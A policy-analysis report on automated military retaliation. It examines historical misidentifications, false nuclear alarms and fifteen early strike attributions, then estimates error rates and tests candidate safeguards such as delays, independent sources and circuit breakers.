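| 8 nautical miles, at impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 to 7,800 feet |

Several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell into the sea.

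The crew's first mistake was to misidentify the airliner. An operator selected it on his screen as it took off but left his IFF equipment aimed at Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The equipment picked up a code, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, that the US Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator attributed this code to the airliner, which was sending a different one throughout.

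After that, the sailor who relayed track information told colleagues that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that he had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him.

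Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of a possible threat for less than four of those minutes and had less than a minute to make the final decision. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the large screens he was watching could not show altitude.

The investigators concluded that the captain of the USS Vincennes might not have fired if he had relied only on data from Aegis. This supports trusting machines more, but how strongly depends on the rule a machine would have followed. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the crew had already designated this one "unidentified assumed hostile". Under a rule to fire on any such contact that kept approaching and ignored warnings, a machine would have destroyed the airliner even with perfect altitude data. It would have held fire if the rule had also required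 the aircraft to be descending. The senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal", while Admiral William Crowe doubted that it was decisive.

The captain of the Sides, a nearby American frigate, had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. He considered how close it would come to his ship, the absence of military radar signals and what Iranian aircraft had done before.

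The Vincennes reported 25 minutes after the shootdown that it had destroyed an F-14. Its regional command repeated the claim eight minutes later and took nearly eight hours to report that an airliner was overdue. The inquiry was American and assigned part of the blame to Iran, but its evidence about the altitude is credible because it contradicts the American crew's account.

### Flight 752: a radar facing the wrong way

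Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for a counter-strike. About four hours later, a Revolutionary Guard air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Flight 752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board.

The unit used a Tor, a Russian-made short-range system that carries its radar and missiles on one vehicle. Iran's civil aviation authority said the crew had moved the vehicle and failed to realign it with north, which left its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching the capital from the south-west. The operator tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the permission his orders required, and fired again about half a minute later. A Guard commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the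 operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

On this account, the operator correctly read a display that was wrong because people had set up the equipment incorrectly, and the decision to fire was not automated. The same fault would cause a launch-point trigger to fail. If a radar 100 degrees out of alignment traced a missile back 300 kilometres, it would place the launcher about 460 kilometres from its true position.

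For three days, Iran blamed a technical fault in the aircraft before admitting that it had shot the plane down, so its explanation deserves caution. A Canadian government team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. An Ontario court ruled in 2021 that it was intentional, in a case that Iran did not defend.

### Three American jets over Kuwait, March 2026

At 07:03 Kuwaiti time on 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service still classed the losses as friendly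 fire in data it compiled later that year.

The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with the first findings, reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles, one at each of three US F-15s. Reuters could not verify this, according to Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* adds, from the same report, that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar. If this is right, a pilot fired rather than a missile battery on the ground, and the episode is evidence about how humans identify aircraft, though no public account establishes what his instruments showed or how long he had to decide.

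According to Janes, Iranian pilots later claimed that their low-level raid on an American camp had confused the Kuwaitis, though the pilots had an obvious reason to take credit. Kuwait's defenders also had good reason to fear missing an attacker after the undetected drone strike at Shuaiba a day earlier, and that fear makes firing on a friend more likely.

Experienced crews also misidentify aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, of the same class as Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and nearly hit another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some systemic.

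### Why these are not error rates for retaliation

These shootdowns are evidence of how people and machines identify objects in the air, not of how often automated retaliation would hit the wrong country.

The Patriot's 18 percent depended on thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. A system that retaliated only after an explosion would ignore almost all of those flights, and it would usually have longer to decide because it would not need to act before a missile arrived. Both differences should make retaliation easier than air defence. Retaliation is harder in another respect, because identifying an object may not reveal who sent it. If the Vincennes crew had been right about the F-14, they would also have known that it was Iranian, whereas a correctly identified Shahed could have been launched by any of several parties.

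The sample is also skewed, because governments investigate when a crew shoots down an airliner but rarely publish anything when a crew correctly decides not to fire on one.

The causes of these errors apply to automated retaliation more reliably than their frequency does. The Patriot treated a missing reply as evidence of hostility, and two batteries may have confirmed each other's false track. The Vincennes crew saw the attack they expected, and the Tehran unit relied on a misaligned radar. Any of these faults could corrupt the input to a retaliation system. Replacing the crew with an automated system would remove the misreading aboard the Vincennes, but it would not repair the Tornado's transponder or realign the Tehran radar.

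### Tower 22: a missed drone and a quick attribution

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan near the Syrian and Iraqi borders, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. According to TRT World, two unnamed officials said the next day that the defenders might have confused it with an American drone returning at the same time, so nobody tried to shoot it down. CENTCOM was still assessing the matter. Another American official later said that the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect. If the first explanation is right, the defenders took an enemy for a friend, the reverse of the Tornado accident. No public account gives the time they had to respond or says how much of the identification was automatic.

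President Biden said the same day that the United States was still gathering facts but knew that "radical Iran-backed militant groups operating in Syria and Iraq" were responsible. He presented no radar track or debris. The circumstantial case was strong, because such groups had attacked American forces in the region more than 150 times since October. An umbrella group of Iraqi militias also claimed drone attacks that day on bases in the same border area. On 29 January a Pentagon spokeswoman said that the attack bore the "footprints" of Kataib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia, but that this was not a final assessment. Iran denied involvement.

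Five days after the attack, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria belonging to the militias and Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In December 2024, American prosecutors said the drone's navigation system came from an Iranian company. That supports the Iranian connection but does not show which militia launched the drone.

A trigger based on reports would have identified the right general culprit on the first day but no single target, because Biden's statement covered several groups in two countries. A trigger based on weapon type might have received bad data in the same weeks. An earlier militia attack in Iraq was first described as using ballistic missiles, and the mistake took two weeks to find. On 3 February, CENTCOM's *Clarification of Ballistic Rocket Attack on Al-Assad Airbase Jan. 20* (2024) corrected the description to unguided rockets.

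### Three false warnings of nuclear attack

Nuclear warning systems come closer to automated retaliation than air defences do, because their main purpose is to warn leaders in time to strike back. In each case below, the system gave a false warning of an attack. Each superpower assumed that any attack would come from the other, so nobody needed to ask who was attacking. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

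| Date | What the displays showed | Cause | Check that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, NORAD | A large Soviet missile attack | Data from a simulated attack entered the live warning system | Officers contacted the satellite and radar operators, who had detected nothing |
| 3 and 6 June 1980, NORAD | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty computer chip put false numbers into messages to other headquarters | The displays disagreed with one another, and the sensors had detected nothing |
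| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | One American missile, then four more | Sunlight reflecting off high clouds misled a satellite | The duty officer judged the alarm false, and radar later detected no missiles |

People had a little time to check the warnings. In 1979 they took about six minutes to establish that there was no attack, and fighters had already taken off by then. In June 1980 bomber crews started their engines. In both American cases, computers combined and distributed the warnings automatically, but only people could order a nuclear launch.

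If the United States had automated retaliation based on its warning displays, it would have launched nuclear attacks over a training scenario in 1979 and a defective chip in 1980. Requiring independent sensors to agree first would have prevented both launches, since the sensors had detected nothing and the fault lay in the computers that handled their data.

The Soviet error began in the satellite system's sensor, and the system reported the launches with high confidence. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to pass on a judgement. Ground radar could not yet have detected real missiles, which would still have been below the horizon. Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service. Pakistani radar operators could have drawn a similar inference in 2022 from the arrival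 of a single BrahMos missile.

Petrov later said that he had not been certain. Much of the story comes from him and a former commander. He was not the only safeguard, because his superiors would still have had to decide on any launch. If the published accounts of its logic are correct, Perimeter, which went on duty 16 months later, would not have fired on the same alarm, because it required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

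## How often the first attribution was wrong

The false nuclear warnings are easy to score because no missiles arrived. First accusations after real strikes are harder to score, but fifteen strikes can still be compared on one scale. Twelve appear earlier in this report. The other three are an American missile strike on an Iranian school, a drone attack on the Kremlin, and a series of drone attacks on Erbil in northern Iraq.

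### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

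A week later, President Trump told reporters, "In my opinion, based on what I've seen, that was done by Iran." He added that Iranian munitions had no accuracy. Two sources told the Guardian that CIA officials had given him incorrect information, according to The New Republic. Within days, the press reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible (The Intercept, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). The New York Times (2026) had also verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the naval base beside the school on the day of the strike, and Iran has no Tomahawks.

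The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American targeting data still listed it as a Guard facility. It was separate from the base by about 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to the main targeting database. Some staff expected Maven, the software that combined the targeting data, to flag outdated entries. Its maker, Palantir, denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that the software was at fault.

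The missiles therefore hit what the planners had targeted. Trump was wrong about who had fired them, and also wrong to describe the strike as a miss. By September, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility. In October, officials planned to withhold the full report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

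Iran knew who was bombing it without an American statement. An Iranian machine with a trigger based on weapon type would have correctly identified the United States if somebody had given it Tomahawk fragments. If the trigger had instead been based on reports and had accepted Trump's statement, the machine would have identified Iran as the attacker and therefore as the target for retaliation.

### The Kremlin drones

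Early on 3 May 2023, two drones exploded over the Kremlin about 15 minutes apart. Russian officials said the same day that Ukraine had tried to assassinate President Putin, and Zelensky denied it.

Later that month, American officials said that one of Ukraine's special military or intelligence units was probably responsible. *Ukrainians likely behind Kremlin drone attack, U.S. officials say*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reports that the American officials relied partly on intercepted conversations. Ukrainian officials believed their own side had done it but did not seem to know which unit. The Americans had first considered whether Russia had staged the attack itself to justify escalation, a "false flag", but came to doubt this after overhearing Russian officials who sounded surprised.

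Bertrand and Cohen report in *US intelligence indicates Ukrainians may have launched drone attack on Kremlin* that the United States had only low confidence that a Ukrainian group was behind the attack, and had not ruled out Russians or Ukrainians inside Russia acting independently of any government. US officials did not believe the aim was to kill Putin, who was not in the building.

They thought the drones had taken off in or near Moscow. If so, a Russian system that automatically fired at the launch point would have fired at the Moscow region, even if it had tracked the drones perfectly. Russia later attacked Kyiv with missiles and drones, and Ukraine's military said some of the drones had "for the Kremlin" written on them. It is unclear whether Russia was retaliating or continuing a campaign it would have waged anyway.

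### The Erbil swarms

On 15 July 2026 the US-led coalition's air defences shot down eight explosive drones over Erbil, the capital of Iraq's autonomous Kurdistan Region. Two days later they destroyed 16 more. The drones had flown towards the American presence in the city, which includes a consulate and an airbase. Nobody claimed either attack.

The US Mission in Iraq blamed "Iran-enabled" drone attacks, a phrase that could mean Iran ordered them or merely supplied the drones. Iraq's prime minister condemned the attacks without naming anyone. A spokesman for Kataib Sayyid al-Shuhada, an Iraqi militia that refuses to disarm, denied that any of the allied factions had taken part. Shafaq News' *Who is striking Iraqi Kurdistan?* notes that such factions often act under disposable names while their parent organisations deny involvement, so neither the denial nor the lack of a claim is strong evidence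 of who was responsible.

Finding the launch site might not have identified the attacker. After two drones hit the Khor Mor gas field in the same region in November 2025, Iraqi investigators took a week to trace them to the outskirts of Tuz Khurmatu, a town in northern Iraq. They blamed "outlaws" without naming a group, according to Long War Journal's *Iraq investigation concludes drones struck Khor Mor gas field* (2025).

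### Fifteen first assessments

In the table, "right" means the available evidence supports what the official said, and "wrong" means later evidence contradicts it. "Unsettled" means nobody has publicly established the answer. A dash means the official did not address that part of the attribution.

If an official blamed a whole category, such as Iran-backed militias, the actor is scored as unsettled until someone shows which group fired. Calling a strike an attack counts as saying it was deliberate. Pompeo gets credit for ruling out Yemen even though he named no launch site.

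| Strike | Hours | First assessment | Later finding | Launch place | Actor | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abqaiq and Khurais, 2019 | up to 27 | Pompeo: Iran, and not from Yemen | UN panel rejected the Houthi claim but named no attacker | Right | Unsettled | Right |
| Mian Channu, 2022 | about 24 | Pakistan's military: India | India admitted an accidental launch | Right | Right | – |
| Przewodów, 2022 | about 4 | Unnamed US official: Russia | Almost certainly a Ukrainian air-defence missile | – | Wrong | – |
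| Kremlin, 2023 | under 22 | Russian officials: Ukraine, to kill Putin | US suspects a Ukrainian group, with low confidence | – | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Tower 22, 2024 | under 24 | Biden: Iran-backed militias | Pentagon suspected one militia | – | Unsettled | Right |
| Wyryki-Wola, 2025 | over 48 | Polish diplomat: Russia, aiming at homes | A missile from a Dutch F-35 | – | Wrong | Wrong |
| Minab, 2026 | about 170 | Trump: Iran, with inaccurate munitions | US missiles, aimed using outdated data | – | Wrong | Wrong |
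| Akrotiri, 2026 | 2 to 26 | Healey: Iran and its proxies | Not launched from Iran; attacker unknown | – | Unsettled | Right |
| Nakhchivan, 2026 | under 24 | Azerbaijan: Iran, from Iranian soil | Iran denies it | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Krāslava, 2026 | under 10 | Latvian defence ministry: Ukraine | Debris supports this | – | Right | – |
| Auvere, 2026 | under 21 | Estonian officials: Ukraine, not aimed at Estonia | Origin unproven; no sign of a deliberate act | – | Unsettled | Right |
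| Erbil, July 2026 | unknown | US Mission: "Iran-enabled" | Iraq has named nobody | – | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Lublin province, July 2026 | under 21 | Tusk: Russia | Fragments of a Russian Kh-101 | – | Right | – |
| Eastern Poland, November 2026 | under 24 | Tusk: Russia, on purpose | Three Kh-101s; purpose disputed | – | Right | Unsettled |
| Kuwait, November 2026 | under 2½ | Kuwait: Iran | Iranian-made drone; launcher unknown | – | Unsettled | Unsettled |

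In all three cases where the official named the wrong actor, he blamed an adversary for damage that his own side or a friendly force had done. The officials first attributed Ukraine's missile, the missile fired by a Dutch pilot and the American Tomahawks to an enemy. These errors followed a pattern that a machine would repeat if it selected the most hostile suspect.

Taking longer did not prevent wrong accusations. Two of the three came more than two days after the strike, when prosecutors in Poland and staff at the Pentagon already had reason to doubt them. No official is known to have blamed anyone within the first hour.

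Only three of the fifteen officials mentioned the launch point, so the table tests the report trigger far more than the launch-point trigger.

The scores exclude claims of responsibility and press reports. Claims have a mixed record even in this small group. The Houthis' claim that they attacked Abqaiq was almost certainly false, while India's admission that it launched the BrahMos was true. A network of Russian partisans claimed the Kremlin drones, but American agencies found no evidence for it. After Przewodów, the press erred mostly by repeating or misreading what officials had said, so counting its mistakes would count one error several times.

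### The share that was wrong

Officials named the right actor in four cases and the wrong one in three, so they were wrong in 43 percent of the seven settled cases. Seven cases are very few. A 95% Wilson interval shows how wide a range of underlying error rates would be reasonably compatible with such a small sample, if the cases were independent draws from a larger population. It uses the observed share *p*, the number of cases *n*, and *z* = 1.96, the standard value for 95 percent:

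(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 3/7 = 0.429 and n = 7:

1. z²/n = 3.84/7 = 0.549, so the divisor is 1.549.
2. The midpoint is (0.429 + 0.274)/1.549 = 0.454.
3. The square root is √(0.0350 + 0.0196) = 0.234, so the half-width is 1.96 × 0.234/1.549 = 0.296.
4. The interval runs from 0.454 − 0.296 = 0.158 to 0.454 + 0.296 = 0.750.

An interval of 16 to 75 percent rules out very little. The next table repeats the calculation for each part of the attribution, first using only the settled cases and then including the unsettled ones, counted either as correct or as wrong.

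| Part | Wrong / right / unsettled | Settled cases only | If unsettled ones were right | If unsettled ones were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch place | 0 / 2 / 1 | 0% (0–66%) | 0% (0–56%) | 33% (6–79%) |
| Responsible actor | 3 / 4 / 8 | 43% (16–75%) | 20% (7–45%) | 73% (48–89%) |
| Intent | 2 / 4 / 5 | 33% (10–70%) | 18% (5–48%) | 64% (35–85%) |

The unsettled cases create more uncertainty than sampling error does about how often the first accusation named the wrong actor. Depending on how those cases turn out, the share of wrong accusations among these fifteen strikes could range from a fifth to almost three-quarters. The lower end seems more likely, because several of the unsettled accusations are probably correct. Auvere is the clearest example, and Biden's accusation after Tower 22 was so broad that it could hardly have been wrong.

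Two judgement calls also affect the result. The Minab entry is based on an American accusation, which the United States made a week after carrying out the strike itself. Iranian officials had no reason to look beyond their two open enemies, and using an early Iranian statement that blamed the United States would change the entry from wrong to right. The Wyryki-Wola entry covers only the blame for one damaged house. If it covered the whole incursion, it would also be right, because Russia did send the drones. With both changes, only Przewodów remains wrong, and the share of wrong attributions falls to one in seven, or 14 percent (3–51%).

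### Why this is not a general error rate

The table includes strikes that somebody disputed or that resembled a disputed one. Routine strikes are rarely disputed. On 18 November 2026, eight days before the two Italians died, Kuwait's military announced that its air defences were responding to hostile drones, but did not say where the drones had come from. Kuwait had made near-identical announcements many times that year, according to Gulf News' *US warplanes struck Iran missile site on Qeshm Island*, and none of those attacks is in the table.

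The number of missing cases could be very large. The Kurdistan Regional Government documented 809 drone and missile attacks on its territory between 28 February and 20 April 2026, and Iran-aligned Iraqi factions claimed a large share of them. If the seven settled cases were joined by a hypothetical 1,000 undisputed strikes for which the first official accusation was correct, the share of accusations that named the wrong actor would fall from 43 percent to 0.3 percent (3 in 1,007). Even if all eight unsettled accusations were also wrong, the share would be 1.1 percent (11 in 1,015).

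But an undisputed attribution can be wrong, so some of the imaginary 1,000 would be mistakes that nobody had noticed. During a war, people on both sides expect the enemy to be responsible, and the debris may never be examined. If the fragments at Wyryki-Wola had been too small to identify, people might still think a Russian drone hit the house.

The fifteen cases are also closely related. Seven come from Russia's war with Ukraine and five from the 2026 war with Iran. Four of the strikes landed in Poland, where the same institutions investigated each time. The Wilson formula treats the cases as independent, so its intervals are too narrow.

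A general error rate would require a list of strikes chosen regardless of whether anyone disputed them. For each strike, the list would need to record the first accusation, when it was made and the eventual finding. Published counts do not measure how often the first official to speak was right. The Kurdish tally records attacks and casualties, and Airwars (2026) investigates incidents in which civilians were harmed, including in Minab.

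### Whether a low rate would be low enough

Opponents of automated retaliation can grant that the error rate is very low and still object, because the risk recurs with each retaliation. If each retaliation has an independent probability *e* of hitting the wrong party, the chance of at least one error in *n* retaliations is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

At the invented example's error rate of 0.3 percent, the chance of at least one wrong strike over 100 incidents is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. Over 809 incidents, the number that Iraqi Kurdistan recorded in under eight weeks, the chance is 1 − 0.997⁸⁰⁹, or about 91 percent, and the machine would be expected to strike the wrong party two or three times.

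The arithmetic is correct, but the independence assumption is doubtful. A misaligned radar or a wrong entry in a weapons database would cause the same error repeatedly until somebody fixed it. For a given average error rate, such clustering makes any error less likely in a given period, but makes several errors together more likely. In the extreme case, all 809 responses would depend on a single input with a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong. The chance of any error would then be 0.3 percent, but if the input was wrong, the machine would strike the wrong party 809 times.

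The error rate would also probably be higher during a large attack, as at Przewodów and Wyryki-Wola, so an average over quiet months would understate the risk during one.

The formula also applies to human commanders, who would make mistakes too if they retaliated 809 times on the same evidence. How many is unclear from the fifteen cases, but the cases do show that people can choose not to retaliate after an accusation. Neither Poland nor its allies struck Russia over Przewodów or Wyryki-Wola.

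## The case for delegated retaliation, and which safeguards would have worked

Supporters of delegated retaliation want to remove that freedom to hold back. An attacker who expects the victim's leaders to hesitate, or hopes to kill them first, has less reason to fear retaliation.

### Why a state might give up the choice

Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose work on bargaining shaped Cold War strategy, imagined a "little black box" that would respond to a provocation automatically. Johnson (2023) explains the reasoning in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*. Once an attack has landed, retaliating cannot undo the damage and may bring more of it, so a sensible leader might decline, and the attacker knows this. Setting a machine to respond in advance removes that decision. Schelling also thought an automatic response gives an enemy less reason to test the other side's resolve.

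The argument also applies below the nuclear level. After Abqaiq, neither Saudi Arabia nor the United States announced a military strike. If Iran was behind the attack, it learned that it could halve Saudi oil output and face only sanctions, some cyber attacks and a few more American air defences across the Gulf. Restraint avoided a possible mistake, but it may have made the next attack more attractive. Iran's own forces illustrate another advantage of delegation, since killing their supreme leader in 2026 did not stop them from firing.

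The best-known recent proposal responds to shrinking warning times. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, point out that Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones about 15. They quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes between launch and impact. They propose that the president decide beforehand how to answer each kind of attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the launch. This goes further than Perimeter, because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of weapons still in the air.

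Lowther and McGiffin caution that a system that learns would be hard to build because nobody can train it on repeated nuclear wars, and they call artificial intelligence "no panacea". They write that their main concern is the shrinking time to respond, whichever remedy the United States chooses. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue".

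Some experimental evidence suggests that automation makes threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia. Each respondent read one version of a Russian threat against countries that might help the Estonians. All three studies gave some evidence that an automated nuclear threat is more credible or more effective than one that people would carry out, but the results were inconsistent. Among the public, automated threats also increased support for military spending compared with vague threats, so the threatening state might face a better-armed opponent.

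In that experiment, everyone knew who was threatening whom. Deterrence is weaker when an attacker expects the victim to blame someone else. A machine that reliably retaliates might even help such an attacker by striking the wrong state. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) describes "catalytic escalation", in which a third party's disguised operation sets two other states against each other.

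### Interception cannot wait, but retaliation usually can

Retaliation is less urgent than interception, which has to happen before the incoming weapon lands. A counter-strike can do the attacker just as much harm a few days later, provided the victim still has the forces to deliver it. The United States waited five days after the Tower 22 attack and then hit more than 85 targets.

Lowther and McGiffin consider this answer themselves. Their first alternative to automation is an arsenal that could survive a surprise attack, with missiles that move by road and rail, and they accept that it might deter an enemy. They object that it would require radically changing existing plans and accepting many American deaths in the first strike. The second objection is weaker than it looks, because firing back while missiles are in flight does not save the people those missiles would kill, although it might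 destroy weapons the enemy has not yet launched.

Waiting is sometimes a bad policy. A small state with two airfields may lose both in the first hour. A launch crew may be about to fire again, and only hitting it quickly would prevent that. At Akrotiri, two more drones approached about twelve hours after the first, but nobody knew where the crew was, so a fast response would not have helped. Mobile launchers can also drive away. A late counter-strike then has to hit something else that belongs to the attacker, so the defender must know who was responsible as well as where the launch took place.

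The death of leaders is a weaker reason to use a machine. Iran solved that problem in 2026 by giving its officers advance orders.

### How sure is sure enough

Suppose *p* is the probability that an attribution is right, *B* the benefit of striking the right party and *C* the harm of striking the wrong one, both compared with not striking.

1. A strike has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C.
2. That is positive when pB > (1 − p)C.
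3. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the government should strike only if **p > C/(B + C)**.

If a government values discouraging the next raid at 10 units and puts the harm of attacking an innocent neighbour at 90, its threshold for striking is 90/(10 + 90), or 90 percent certainty that it has identified the attacker. At 80 percent certainty, striking has an expected value of 8 − 18 = −10. At 95 percent, it is 9.5 − 4.5 = 5. If the neighbour had nuclear weapons and the harm of wrongly attacking it were 990, the threshold would rise to 99 percent.

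Officials named the right actor in four of the seven settled cases counted earlier. At that rate, striking would be worthwhile only if a mistaken strike did less than one and a third times as much harm as a correct one did good.

To be "right", an attribution has to be correct about intent as well as origin. In 2022 Pakistan might have been 99 percent sure that the missile came from India but only 60 percent sure that, if it did, India had fired it deliberately. A system triggered by launch point alone would have used the 99 percent figure. Multiplying the two gives 59 percent, far below the imaginary government's threshold.

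The formula also requires a programmer to set *B* and *C* in peacetime, before anyone knows the circumstances of a strike. On the night of Przewodów, a leader who had heard the first report could have taken into account that a mistaken strike on Russia would mean war between NATO and a nuclear power.

Waiting can be worthwhile even above the threshold. Let *D* be the expected harm from delaying and *q* the share of wrong accusations that an investigation would expose during the delay, and assume the investigation never clears a guilty party. Waiting then avoids an expected harm of q(1 − p)C, so a government that would otherwise strike at once should wait if D < q(1 − p)C.

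The imaginary government is 95 percent sure, and an investigation would expose half of any mistakes, so it should wait if the delay would do less than 0.5 × 0.05 × 90 = 2.25 units of harm. That is nearly a quarter of what it hopes to gain by striking. A day spent collecting fragments would often do less harm than that. But the government should not wait if the same crew were about to launch another raid that would do 20 units of harm, and a strike now would stop it.

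### Two sources, or one source twice

How much a second indicator adds depends on where it came from. Suppose the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and an indicator points to it 80 percent of the time if it is guilty and 20 percent of the time if it is innocent. One such indicator changes the odds of guilt from 1:1 to 4:1, because 0.8/0.2 = 4. The table shows the effect of a second indicator of the same quality that also points to the suspect.

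| Second indicator | Odds of guilt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 16:1 | 94% |
| Copies the first half the time | 6:1 | 86% |
| Always copies the first | 4:1 | 80% |

In the middle row, both indicators point to a guilty suspect with probability 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72 and to an innocent one with probability 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12, so the ratio is 6. Only the independent pair passes the 90 percent threshold.

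Sources often repeat one another's information, and this is hard to see from outside. Italy's accusation over Kuwait relied on Kuwaiti information, and the two Patriot batteries in 2003 may have reported the same false track. The International Court of Justice (2003), the UN court that hears disputes between states, refused to count press reports blaming Iran for an attack on a tanker because it could not tell what they were based on. It noted that widespread reports may come from one source, in which case they have "no greater value as evidence than the original source". A machine could apply that principle only if somebody recorded where each report came from.

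### Five safeguards and the strikes they would have stopped

The table tests five safeguards on the hypothetical systems from the earlier replays. In each row the safeguard is the only one in use.

| Safeguard | Strike it would have stopped | Strike it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A 24-hour delay, then a fresh check of official statements | Russia, after Przewodów | Ukraine, after Przewodów |
| Two independent sources | Russia, after the Krāslava drone | Russia, over the house in Wyryki-Wola |
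| A hotline attempt before firing | Possibly India, after the BrahMos crash | Russia, after Przewodów |
| No strike while the actor is unsettled | Iran, after Akrotiri | India, after the BrahMos crash |
| A circuit breaker that allows one automatic strike | The second round between India and Pakistan | The first strike in every case |

**A fixed delay** helps only if the correction arrives before it expires. After Przewodów, a 24-hour delay would have been long enough for Poland's president to say that the missile was probably Ukrainian. But a system that checked whether the Associated Press had withdrawn its story would still have struck Russia, because the withdrawal came about two hours after the delay would have ended. India took about 50 hours to admit the BrahMos launch, and Britain took more than two days to rule out a launch from Iran. The first press report that a defender's missile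 had hit the house in Wyryki-Wola took six days. A week's delay would have been long enough for all these cases, but prosecutors needed a year to confirm what had hit the house.

Requiring **two independent sources** protects against a bad sensor or a bad tip. It does not help when both sources are accurate but neither establishes the fact that matters, as at Wyryki-Wola, where neither showed what had hit the roof.

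A safeguard that requires **a hotline attempt** before retaliation needs a rule for unanswered calls. If the machine may fire when no one answers, the safeguard would have failed on the night of Przewodów, when Milley could not reach Gerasimov. But if it must wait for an answer, an attacker can avoid retaliation by not picking up. The call would have been most useful in the 2022 India-Pakistan case, because India had a working line and an innocent explanation, provided Pakistan believed it.

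**Doing nothing while attribution is unsettled** prevents more doubtful strikes than any other safeguard here. It would have held back strikes on Iran after the Kuwait and Akrotiri attacks, and on whichever country a program selected after Abqaiq. However, it lets attackers who hide well go unpunished. The government also has to decide who may declare a case settled, because a finding can remain disputed, as Ukraine still rejects the one on Przewodów.

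**Circuit breakers** come from stock markets, where American exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent in a day, stops again at 13 percent, and ends for the day at 20 percent. The military version would let a system fire once, or fire up to a set number of weapons, and then lock until a person reset it. This would help against a repeated fault, such as a wrong database entry that sends every counter-strike to the same innocent country.

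The comparison with markets fails in two ways. No authority can halt two hostile armies at the same moment, the way an exchange can halt buyers and sellers, and nobody can cancel an explosion the way an exchange can cancel trades made in obvious error. If only Pakistan's system had a circuit breaker, India's could keep firing while Pakistan's was locked.

None of the five requires checking whether the attack was deliberate. Extending the "do nothing" default to cases where intent is unsettled or the attack is known to be accidental would have prevented the machine's strikes on India in 2022, on Ukraine after Przewodów and on Russia over Wyryki-Wola. This is the most effective change available, but a machine that waits for proof of intent will rarely fire within days, if at all, so it loses most of the credibility that Schelling's black box was supposed to provide.

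### Would an AI adviser do better than a fixed rule?

A person would still decide whether to retaliate, but a language model can use evidence that is hard to write into a rule. It might flag that "Russian-made" does not mean "fired by Russia", that two articles cite the same official, or that a country starting a war would probably send more than one missile.

The danger is that the person stops checking the machine's conclusions. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how the Soviet false alarm of 1983 reached Petrov with a siren, a red screen flashing "launch" and a confidence rating of "highest", and says such alerts can make people more inclined to trust the machine. Petrov doubted the alarm anyway, but an automated adviser that explained its conclusion in fluent paragraphs might be harder to doubt than a flashing screen.

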